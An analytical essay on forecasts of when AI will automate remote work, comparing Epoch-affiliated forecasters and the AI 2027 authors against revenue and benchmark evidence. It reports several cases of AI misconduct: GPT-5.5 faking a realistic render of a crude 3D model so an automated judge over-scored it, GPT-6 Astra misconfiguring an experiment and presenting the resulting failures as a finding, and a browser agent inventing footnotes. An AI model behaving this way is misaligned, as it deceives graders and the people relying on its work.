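Anthropic's accounts now provide a better test than the industry average did. In the first nine months of 2026, its spending on computing and infrastructure rose by 329%, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), while its revenue rose by about 1,200%. It earned $1.77 of revenue for every dollar of this spending, up from 58 cents a year earlier. Some of this may be business won from competitors, and Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales inflates the level of its revenue. Even so,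 a threefold rise in revenue per dollar spent is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI revenue grows only as fast as the supply of chips, at least for the company that sells the most AI for programming.

Revenue doesn't show whether AI is speeding up research, the question on which Greenblatt and Erdil differ most. METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is more relevant. It found a twofold acceleration, far short of the tenfold one to which Erdil gave a 10% chance. But Erdil had also written that he expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, he has already been wrong about one company, while Nvidia's revenue is still about a fortieth of his target.

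## Did other forecasters with Epoch ties change their dates?

Too few of these forecasters have given new dates to show whether their forecasts moved in the same direction. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, gave an estimate in 2026 that was close to his earlier one. Erdil and Barnett don't appear to have published new medians that year, though they may have changed their minds since 2025.

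In September 2025, director Jaime Sevilla and head of data and trends Yafah Edelman, who both stayed at Epoch, each gave a date. Both dates were about ten years earlier than Erdil's, but Sevilla's was the year he thought most likely, and his median may be almost the same as Erdil's.

| Forecaster | Date stated | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | June 2025 | Full automation of all work | 10 to 20 years (2035 to 2045) |
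| Erdil and Besiroglu | June 2025 | Full automation of all work | 20 to 30 years (2045 to 2055) |
| Edelman | September 2025 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050 |
| Sevilla | September 2025 | The same | Most likely year 2034, median perhaps a decade later |
| Besiroglu | 2026 | Most work in the US economy automated | One to three decades (2036 to 2056) |

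### The Mechanize founders in 2025

All three Mechanize founders gave dates to the New York Times for a report that The Star reprinted on 12 June 2025 as *This AI company wants to take your job*. According to Outsource Accelerator's summary of the report, *AI startup Mechanize seeks to fully automate work*, Barnett thought full automation could take 10 to 20 years, while Erdil and Besiroglu expected 20 to 30. The summary gives no probabilities for these ranges, so it's unclear how likely the founders thought an earlier or later date was.

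Erdil's June estimate of 20 to 30 years for full automation of all work doesn't suggest that he had changed his mind. Seven weeks earlier, he had estimated that automating remote work would take about twenty years. Automating all work is harder because it includes jobs in warehouses, kitchens and hospitals, and the June range allows up to a decade more for the robots to do them.

Besiroglu's view is less clear. He told Patel in April that he expected a drop-in remote worker about five years sooner than Erdil did, yet the description of that episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), gives both men "2045+ timelines". By June they were giving the same range. These statements are so loose that a five-year difference between them could easily be due to rounding.

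Barnett's dates depend heavily on the milestone. In his March conversation with Erdil, he put AI capable enough to allow 30% annual growth 10 to 15 years away, or perhaps less. But he was only 70% to 80% sure that growth would exceed 30% even with cheap AI that was as good as people at everything, so his median for the growth itself was about 20 years, or slightly more. The June range could therefore look like a delay, an advance or no change, depending on which March figure it is compared with.

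### The evidence Erdil said he was watching

Erdil hasn't published a new date, but in March 2025 he said what kind of evidence had changed his view and what he thought was missing.

He had changed his view because of AI companies' revenue. In the 2023 dialogue, he thought the leading companies might have annual revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion in ten years. By March 2025, he expected them to reach that level in 2028 or 2029. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so at least the lower figure came sooner than even his revised guess.

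He thought AI lacked agency, the ability to carry out a plan, notice when it has gone wrong and adapt it. He said that in five years AI had gone from being worse at competitive programming than nearly any human programmer to being among the best in the world, but he saw much slower progress in agency. His example was Claude playing a Pokémon game. Claude's training data included many walkthroughs, and it could have told a human player what to do next, but it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Barnett had seen similar problems when he gave routine computer tasks to OpenAI's Operator agent, which kept going back over the same content or failed to find the button for the next page.

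Erdil drew a rough rule from Moravec's paradox: if people vary enormously at a skill, evolution probably hasn't optimised them for it, so the skill should be comparatively easy to automate. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computation, including gains from better software, to go from decent club player to world champion. People differ far less at running or using a fork. Erdil thought ordinary competence at planning and adapting was more like running, which would explain why it looks unimpressive in a person and is so hard to build. He called the rule a tendency with counterexamples.

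The evidence on agency since then is more mixed than the evidence on revenue. On real research tasks that take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate between March and October 2026, but they still failed more than half the time. Erdil could reasonably take this as the trend in agency that he couldn't find in 2025. He could also point out that these tasks come from inside an AI company, whose staff know exactly what the agents are good at.

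In March, Barnett asked Erdil why people who keep shortening their timelines don't make the rest of the revision now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised often enough to suspect a bias. Before he knew much about AI, he might have given a median of 200 years until 30% annual growth, whereas Barnett had started with a date in the late 21st century. Barnett suggested that they had started with different dates and reacted to the same news in the same way. If so, more good news about AI could bring both their dates forward and still leave those dates many years apart.

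### Besiroglu in 2026

Besiroglu was still running Mechanize when he joined a panel with two economists in 2026. He expected AI to keep gradually taking over knowledge workers' tasks in software, finance, consulting and other fields for the next one to five years, without a drastic acceleration. Over one to three decades, he expected very widespread automation, probably covering most work in the US economy, and thought it pretty likely that the economy would come to spend more on computing than on human workers. The transcript is rough and misspells his name, so the broad ranges are more reliable than the exact wording.

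This is the closest thing to a restated forecast from any of the three founders. It starts ten years earlier than the range he gave the Times, but "most work" is an easier milestone than all work, so the earlier start doesn't necessarily mean he had become more optimistic. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which compared many forecasters, had already identified him as an exception to the general move towards sooner dates between 2023 and 2025.

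Besiroglu disagrees most with the AI 2027 authors about programming. He said AI would eventually do everything a software engineer can do, but only after a couple of decades. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a company can have an Automated Coder while its engineers still do useful work. But the definitions can't explain the disagreement about acceleration. By November, Lifland and his colleagues expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, when Besiroglu still expected gradual change.

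He said this before METR studied Anthropic, so he may see it differently now. His company, Mechanize, let job applicants use any AI tools on a take-home test, and most of them did worse than the AI would have done alone, because they interfered with it or imposed bad design choices. But he planned to hire about fifty junior engineers that year. A take-home test is short and self-contained, and the job apparently involved enough other work that he still wanted people for it.

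Mechanize's business depends on closing that gap. It builds simulated workplaces, with email, Slack, a browser and coding tools, and trains AI in them by rewarding success and penalising failure. Besiroglu told the Times it was "effectively like creating a very boring video game". If AI lacks agency, this kind of training is an obvious way to supply it, and AI companies' demand for these environments suggests they agree.

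In August Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) reported, citing Business Insider, that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. Investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million in a funding round announced earlier in the year. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him at Google DeepMind since August.

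Google wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. Tools that help with that could be worth $1.5 billion whether full automation of remote work is five years away or thirty, so the price is not a forecast of automation.

### Sevilla and Edelman on code

Sevilla and Edelman gave their forecast on Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, in an episode released on 4 September 2025. They described the course they thought most likely if current trends continued and governments didn't intervene. Sevilla started to call it the default Epoch model, then withdrew the name because their colleagues wouldn't necessarily agree. Epoch AI's transcript doesn't label the speaker for most lines, so readers sometimes have to infer who is speaking from context.

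Both expected AI to be able to write all code by 2030, but they disagreed about whether anybody would check that code. Edelman already had ChatGPT write nearly all of her code.

Sevilla expected software engineers to keep reviewing most code because companies care about security and wouldn't want to depend on a program that only the AI understands. Edelman thought the AI's code would be better than the reviewer's. She said that a reviewer who repeatedly reports a mistake and then finds that the AI was right will stop looking carefully, and that a company that skips the review can charge less for a product that customers can't tell from a reviewed one. Sevilla objected that firms would then be paying people merely to operate the AI. Edelman agreed, and expected competitors to notice and undercut those firms.

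This matters for dating automation, because a job can still exist after AI has taken over the work people did in it. Edelman expected many jobs to stop requiring skill before they disappeared, as employers found that an unskilled person with AI did as well as an expert. That stage would not show up in a survey of employment, although it might show up in wages. Neither of them thought engineers would be gone by 2030. They expected people to still decide what to build, test it and talk to other teams, which many senior engineers already spend most of their time doing.

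### How they reached the mid-2030s

Their main milestone was AI that can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a human. Edelman said she usually answers 2035, but that nobody should mistake this for a definitive date. Sevilla called his own reasoning very crude.

He expected the largest training run of 2030 to use about 10²⁹ operations, roughly a thousand times more than the largest runs of 2025. He likened this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected a long tail of hard-to-automate tasks to remain, and guessed that automating them would take about another 100-fold increase. Allowing for slower construction of data centres after 2030, he thought training runs might reach that size by 2034.

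Edelman's rule of thumb for construction implies a later date than Sevilla's 2034. She thought investors would commit about ten times what AI currently earns, because they don't want to overshoot demand by several orders of magnitude. She also thought the first tenfold expansion would take one year and each later one a year longer than the last. Starting in autumn 2025, a thousandfold expansion would then take until 2031, and another hundredfold until 2040. She described the numbers as very approximate, and better chips would add computing power without more building. Still, Sevilla's date seems to require construction to slow less than she expected.

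Sevilla's most likely year was 2034, but he put his median substantially later, "potentially a decade later", because he could think of more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. A decade later would be about 2044, one year before Erdil's date for remote work. Someone who heard only "2034" would conclude that Sevilla, Epoch's director, was far more bullish than Erdil. People confused mode and median in the same way after AI 2027 came out. Edelman wasn't sure that her own median was that far from her most likely year.

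The milestones also differ slightly. The cognitive tasks Sevilla thought would be hard to automate included fine motor control, which remote workers don't need, as well as keeping track of a strategic situation and staying coherent over time. Edelman agreed about motor control but was less convinced by the others. If motor control turned out to be the last to be automated, remote work would be automatable before Sevilla and Edelman's date. But their date is for capability, and Erdil's is for deployment. Edelman thought deployment would lag capability by perhaps a year or two, and possibly only months, because AI companies can add a feature to an app that people already have on their phones.

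### Remote work and 10% growth

Epoch had estimated that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks that need no physical presence. Erdil set his revenue target using a different measure, the 46% of wages that go to people whose jobs can be done from home. These jobs tend to pay well, so their share of wages is larger than their share of working time. Epoch's figure counts individual tasks, so it presumably also includes some desk work by people who must do the rest of their job in person.

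Sevilla thought automating this share could raise economic growth from about 2% a year today to 10% by 2035. He used a rule of thumb that automating 1% of all tasks in a year adds one percentage point to that year's growth. If remote tasks were automated evenly over ten years, they would add only three points a year. Adding eight points would require automating 8% of all tasks each year, and at that rate the remote tasks would run out in less than four years. This is consistent with his description of the faster growth as a burst lasting a few years. Edelman was less sure of the rule and thought growth might not increase until much more work had been automated.

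Sevilla's forecast of 10% growth by 2035 is bold even by Epoch's standards. In March, Barnett had expected 5% growth in 10 to 15 years, and Erdil had expected it in about 35 years. Sevilla joked that economists would call his forecast insanely high and AI researchers would call it insanely low.

He thought the economy would need robots for anything faster. In their most likely scenario, companies start building them in large numbers around 2035 and have hundreds of millions by 2038, and machines can replace nearly all human labour by about 2040. This last milestone is the only one that the Mechanize founders also dated. Sevilla and Edelman's date is in the middle of Barnett's range and at least five years earlier than Erdil and Besiroglu's. Edelman estimated that a humanoid robot that was worse than a person cost between $100,000 and $1 million, so 100 million of them would cost at least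 $10 trillion.

Edelman wanted a written baseline that people could check after two years. She said AI would look far more impressive by then even if progress were slow, and that this alone would tempt people to shorten their timelines. After one year, revenue is well ahead of the baseline. Sevilla thought AI companies could double their revenue every year until 2030. At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue would have grown from about $20 billion in the summer of 2025 to $40 billion a year later. It reached about $108 billion, which doubling would have produced in early 2028. That alone is a reason to expect a date somewhat earlier than the mid-2030s. Neither Edelman nor Sevilla appears to have published a revised date.

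### What Epoch published in 2026

Epoch's publications in 2026 bear on these dates without stating new ones.

The clearest measurement is Epoch's finding that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. This is a reason to forecast earlier dates only for people who were still extrapolating the older trend, because the faster pace began a year before the forecasts of spring 2025 and has stayed roughly constant since, at 14 or 15 points a year.

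In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) also questioned what such scores can reveal about jobs, calling it "fundamentally flawed" to anticipate job automation by building ever more complex benchmarks. Its example was GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped write, probably at a cost of millions of dollars. Since Epoch calculates the index from benchmarks, this criticism makes the index a weaker guide to remote work, but it doesn't favour earlier or later dates.

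Two other publications concern the automation of AI research. In June, Epoch proposed a way to track this automation, which could eventually supply evidence but contains no forecast. In July, it published a report by the economist Phil Trammell on the limits to dividing research among many AIs. Such limits suggest later dates, because a company that can run a thousand times more AI researchers gains much less if they can't usefully split up the work.

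Sevilla and Edelman had argued about the same question. Edelman suggested that a thousandfold increase in researchers might produce a decade or two of scientific progress within a year. When Sevilla called that wild, she lowered her estimate to about three years of progress in a typical field and a decade in some. Sevilla thought there was a limit to how well anyone can choose the next experiment, so a million scientists working on that choice would soon have little to add, whereas Edelman imagined them running separate experiments.

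Sevilla and Edelman both thought that progress in AI research most likely depends on large experiments, and therefore on computing power. Edelman added that if this were wrong, automating AI researchers would lead to superintelligence almost at once, and the ending of AI 2027 would look "basically correct". METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far on whether they are right. It found that training compute didn't explain the speed-up, which is some evidence against the view that computing power sets the pace, but Sevilla and Edelman were talking mainly about the computing power used for experiments.

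## How much remote work outside programming could AI do by late 2026?

The AI 2027 authors based their 2026 revisions mainly on software engineering and AI research. The evidence is mixed on other remote work, such as drawing floor plans, editing videos, writing reports and moving text between websites. By November 2026, the best model could complete about 40% of a varied set of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. But when Epoch tried the same model on its own office work, the results fell short of what Epoch expects from employees.

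### The Remote Labor Index

The research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to test AI agents on real freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remote Labor Index* that they got most of the projects by paying freelancers on the marketplace Upwork for samples of past work. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

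Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to carry it out, and the work the freelancer delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then decide by majority whether its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. A partly finished job gets no credit. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards.

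In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, or 2.5%. According to the index's results page, nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. In some, a house's design changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and data retrieval.

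| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reported the November score from the leaderboard. Fable 5.2 was far ahead of the next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

Part of the rise comes from a better test setup. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by July agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center for AI Safety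 hasn't separated the effect of these changes from the effect of better models. But Opus 4.8 had the same new tools and scored only 8.3%, so the setup alone can't explain a score of 41.3%.

The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months, but that can't last because two more doublings would take it past 100%. It is more sensible to extrapolate the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which rose from about 1 to 39 in October 2025 to about 7 to 10 in November 2026. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the best model will complete 90% of the projects by late summer 2027. If Fable 5.2 is an outlier and Opus 5.5 better represents the trend, the best model will reach 90% in mid-2028.

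Even a score of 90% on this index would leave a lot of remote work untested. The index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, such as customer service and tutoring, and projects whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes some work, such as back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily check it in a web browser. Employees also spend much of their time finding out what the boss wants and getting files from colleagues, whereas a freelance project comes with the instructions and files provided.

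If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project in July, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, because only 15.8% of attempts succeeded. The average freelancer's price was $633. At November's success rate, the same budget would have cost about $360 per acceptable result, which is still more than the median price. Someone would also have to pick out the acceptable results. Agents may well have spent less than their limits, so these costs are upper bounds.

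### Why GDPval gives a rosier picture

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI's work with that of professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it. The same model completed at most 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI).

Differences in scoring probably don't explain most of this gap. Both benchmarks compare the AI's work with a professional's and count how often it is at least as good. The RLI's evaluators also ask whether a client would accept the work, which is a stricter test if the professional's version is only slightly better or both versions are poor. That difference alone seems unlikely to lower a score from parity to 2.5%.

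Task length, a more obvious explanation, probably accounts for little of the gap between the two benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues did find that RLI projects took people more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier comparable benchmarks, and longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. But within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. This also makes it hard to apply METR's time horizons to remote work in general, since that method is based on the assumption that AI does worse on longer tasks.

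The type of work probably matters most. GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, according to Mazeika and colleagues. The RLI has much more design, audio, video and 3D modelling. For example, an architect's client might want a floor plan, a 3D model and several pictures of the finished room that all match. To check them, an AI agent has to open several specialist programs and look at the results, which AI still does poorly.

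The two benchmarks don't clearly differ in the context they supply, but both differ from an ordinary job because they give the model a self-contained task and the material it needs. Mazeika and colleagues checked that their briefs and files were sufficient. In its criticism of GDPval, Epoch AI said that benchmarks favour clean, closed-ended tasks because researchers want to run them quickly and often, whereas real work is messier.

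Automated grading can also make models look more capable than they are. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and tuned it until its results for older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from humans, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of it. The judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D model to catch this. GDPval also has an automated grader, which OpenAI found agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. That's a much smaller error, but the grader could still do worse on new models, as the RLI judge did.

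OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal benchmark with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra had. The article doesn't give either model's score, so we can't yet tell whether longer assignments bring OpenAI's results closer to the RLI's.

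### Operating a computer

The OSWorld benchmarks test whether AI can use ordinary programs through a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a remote worker would. This ability could be important even for simple office jobs, because companies use a lot of software that can't be operated any other way.

By September 2026, the leading models were almost level on the newer version, OSWorld 2. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 72.9% and GPT-6 Astra 72.6%. The comparison doesn't specify whether these scores measure full completion or partial credit. An agent that fills in every field of an expense form but never submits it might get 90% with partial credit, but zero for full completion. A score of 73% could therefore mean that the agent finishes nearly three-quarters of its tasks, or that it finishes far fewer but often gets most of the way.

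Even on the more favourable reading, reliability is still a problem. If an agent fully completes 73% of tasks and its failures are independent, it has about a 4% chance of completing ten in a row. Many office jobs involve far more than ten such tasks a day, although an agent that notices its mistakes can try again.

Scores are lower on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9% in November, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

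In February, Epoch AI cited a finding that AI time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. A model that could do a five-hour programming task might manage only visual computer tasks of three to eight minutes. However, the shorter horizons were growing at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. At that rate, the horizon for visual computer use would take between two and three years to reach the current programming horizon if the gap were 40-fold, and more than three years if it were 100-fold.

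### Epoch tests AI on its own jobs

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried a less formal approach in February 2026. He picked three tasks that he and his colleagues had done and that he expected to be difficult for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it, then judged whether he would use the result in practice. None of the three results met that standard.

| Task | Where the agent failed | 50% chance of success by |
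|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model | Wrong results and missing features | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write an article from survey data | Errors, unsupported claims and stiff writing | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Invented footnotes and trouble copying text | Mid-2028 |

The dates are Ho's own forecasts. He gave each task a 5% or 10% chance of success by the end of 2026.

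For the website task, Claude Code built a working interface for Epoch's model of AI automation, which has more than forty parameters. The result seemed good at first, but many of its predictions were very different from the real model's. For the article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds, as his colleagues would have done for him. Claude fixed some problems but created others, and Ho eventually thought it would be easier to start again.

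Publishing an article usually takes Epoch's staff two hours of dull work. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy all the text out of Google Docs, and at one point began reading the document one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. When its cursor hovered over the publish button, Ho worried that it would send the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

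Ho expected AI to do large chunks of his job sometime between 2027 and 2029, and the whole job "a handful more years" after that. As AI took over some tasks, he expected to spend more time on others, including some that nobody thinks of as separate tasks until the rest are automated. If AI could prepare good questions for a podcast, for example, a person would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-ups. His forecast for the whole job is closer to Sevilla and Edelman's mid-2030s than to Erdil's 2045, though it covers only his own job.

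In October, his colleagues Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded the exercise in *We tried to automate Epoch*, grading AI on tasks such as graphic design and planning research by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. However, all of the models' work would still have been rejected or needed revision, and some of the requirements they met may have been the easy ones.

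While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but any reasonably careful one would look at the empty answers before writing them up. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's charts but still produced one with too much information to read easily.

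AI did well enough at basic charts that Epoch removed that task from the evaluation and partly automated it in its daily work. Hong (2026) later tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard for employees.

Fable 5.2 can fail Epoch's tests and still complete 41% of RLI projects. Epoch would hand over a category of work only if the results were acceptable most of the time, whereas the RLI counts every success, even in categories where the model usually fails. Epoch's tasks also require models to find out how the organisation likes things done, whereas freelance briefs spell out much more of this. But Epoch's tests cover one small research organisation, so they are a much less representative sample of remote work than the RLI.

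### Sudden waves or a rising tide?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study published in April and revised in July, uses a far larger set of tasks to examine whether AI takes over work suddenly, in a "crashing wave", or gradually, in a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, AI nearly always succeeds on tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails on longer ones. Each new model raises that limit, and workers whose tasks are just above it see AI go from useless to competent within a short time. In a rising tide, task length matters much less, and each new model does somewhat better at everything.

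They started with the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This left out purely physical work. They then collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and had five of 41 models attempt each example. People experienced in the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, though it only met the minimum requirements.

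Across all models, 60% of answers reached that level. About half were as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The researchers fitted this relationship between the chance of success, *p*, and the number of minutes the task takes a person, *T*:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T).

The MIT curve gives a success rate of 63% for one-hour tasks and 57% for ten-hour tasks. This supports a rising tide because the decline is much smaller than the one METR found on software and research tasks. Newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length. In roughly half of the job families, task length had no statistically significant effect on success.

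Time horizons are also misleading when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, and new models were gaining 8 to 10 points a year, so they needed only 2.7 months to do equally well on tasks twice as long. That is shorter than METR's doubling time. Yet the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. A forecaster using the time horizon would therefore expect automation very soon, while one using the failure rate would expect to wait many years for reliable AI.

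If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to produce minimally acceptable work on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. For work as good as an average employee's, they expect 85% to 96%. They treat these projections as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow.

AI that can do almost all tasks is still far from being able to do all of them. In late 2025, the best models failed on slightly under 30% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. If the failure rate keeps halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, it will reach 1% between about 2036 and 2039.

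The MIT results can't show how well AI does a whole job, because the models answered separate questions in text, often for jobs with physical parts. The highest success rate, 69%, was in installation, maintenance and repair, but a good written answer doesn't show that AI can do the physical work. The ratings may also be generous, because an experienced worker can judge whether an answer looks acceptable without finding out what would happen if somebody acted on it. In autumn 2025 the best models could satisfy these workers about 70% of the time, while the best agent satisfied the RLI's evaluators 2.5% of the time.

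The rising-tide pattern also only partly fits the RLI. Success on the RLI doesn't depend much on project length, as Mertens and colleagues would predict. But they thought AI was unlikely to overtake people across large groups of tasks from one year to the next, whereas the best RLI score rose by nearly 39 points in a year, which is probably closer to a wave. Their data end in the third quarter of 2025, before most of this rise, so a new round of ratings might show faster progress.

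### What the forecasters could take from this

Kokotajlo and Lifland could cite the RLI as evidence that progress in 2026 wasn't limited to programming. It involves long projects with no ready-made tests, including kinds of visual work that AI did very badly a year earlier. Extending the trend in the odds gives 90% completion in 2027 or 2028, which fits their November forecast for white-collar work. But even that would leave a tenth of the projects undone, and it wouldn't show whether AI could do the work the index excludes. They would need AI research to speed up progress on everything else, as their forecast assumes.

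Erdil could argue that the mistakes in GPT-6 Astra's experiment fit his view that AI lacks agency, as does the need for a second agent to tell the first that its work isn't finished. He could also say that his milestone is about deployment, and that a model's ability to do two-fifths of clients' projects doesn't mean clients have handed them over.

Still, the RLI is stronger evidence against a date around 2045 than Epoch's tests are against a date around 2030. Ho, who watched AI fail all three of his tasks, gave it even odds of doing each of them within about three years. To defend a twenty-year timeline given this evidence, Erdil would have to argue that the remaining tasks are much harder than the ones AI has learned since 2025, or that employers will be very slow to hand work over to AI. The MIT trend conflicts less with his forecast, since on that trend AI would still fail a noticeable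 share of short written tasks well into the 2030s.

None of the forecasters appears to have used the RLI, GDPval or the MIT study to revise a date. Erdil gave his last published estimate in June 2025, before any of the three existed. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted a score of 65% on the original OSWorld by mid-2025, but OSWorld 2 is a different test, so its scores can't show whether that prediction was right. Epoch does collect RLI scores on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

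## Did the camps converge, or did they change what they were forecasting?

The AI 2027 authors and Erdil have hardly converged since spring 2025. On the most comparable milestones available, Kokotajlo's date was about 17 years earlier than Erdil's in April 2025 and about 16 years earlier in April 2026. The gap had been 36 years in November 2023, and it narrowed almost entirely because Erdil moved his date earlier. The AI 2027 authors have more than once changed what they were forecasting. Their switch to a new coding milestone probably obscures only a few months of delay in their forecast, but a condition they adopted in August 2026 could matter much more.

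### How the milestones compare

When Filan asked Lifland on the podcast AXRP why the AI 2027 scenario had superhuman AI arriving that year, Lifland asked what he meant by "superhuman", explaining that the answer "changes depending on what milestone you're talking about". The AI 2027 authors have used five milestones since 2023.

| Milestone | When they used it | Compared with full automation of remote work |
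|---|---|---|
| AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | November 2023 (Kokotajlo) | The same kind of work, but AI only has to be able to do it |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | April 2025 | Only the coding involved in AI research |
| Automated Coder (AC) | From December 2025 | Only coding, and human engineers may still be useful |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | From April 2025, and for the main forecast in November 2026 | Only AI research, including the choice of experiments |
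| TED-AI | As their meaning of AGI | All cognitive work at the level of top experts, but perhaps inside a single company |

TED-AI is the closest match to Erdil's milestone. It is harder to reach in that AI could replace most remote workers without matching top experts. But a company could have a TED-AI that no customer has ever used, which makes it easier to reach than Erdil's milestone, which requires AI to be doing the work and earning the money.

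The group's definition of TED-AI also refers directly to remote work. In a footnote to Redwood Research's spring 2026 post, Greenblatt worried that this made the definition a bit weaker than the group intended. He added his own requirement that the AI beat human experts at purely remote work in any reasonably important field of research.

The AI Futures Project's record of its AGI forecasts includes forecasts of other events, because the group compiled Kokotajlo's history from whatever he had said at the time. The entry for November 2020 is a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, and the source for April 2025 gives his median for an intelligence explosion. Someone who expects AI research to take off soon after coding is automated has little reason to separate these events from AGI. Erdil expects no such take-off, so he has good reason to separate them.

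The switch from the SC to the AC makes the delay in Lifland's forecast during 2025 look smaller than it was. His median for the SC was 2030 in April 2025, and his median for the AC was early 2032 at the beginning of 2026, a difference of about a year and a half. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, he describes the SC as "similar but somewhat stronger" than the AC, so his median for the SC must have moved back by more than that.

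The April 2025 models give a rough idea of how much further. The AC mainly leaves out the SC's figures for speed and price. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed about four months for reaching those figures in one model, and Lifland allowed about seven months of progress in the other. Switching from the SC to the AC therefore probably makes a difference of less than a year.

By August 2026 Lifland's AC median was January 2030. That is half a year earlier than his old SC date of "2030", if that means the middle of the year. Since AC is an easier milestone than SC, his forecast was roughly back where it had started.

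His AGI medians avoid this problem, and they moved back three and a half years over the same period, from 2031 to January 2035. Most of the difference isn't due to relabelling. In April 2025 he put AGI one year after the SC, but by January 2026 he had it almost three years after the AC. He had become less confident that general ability would follow quickly once AI could code.

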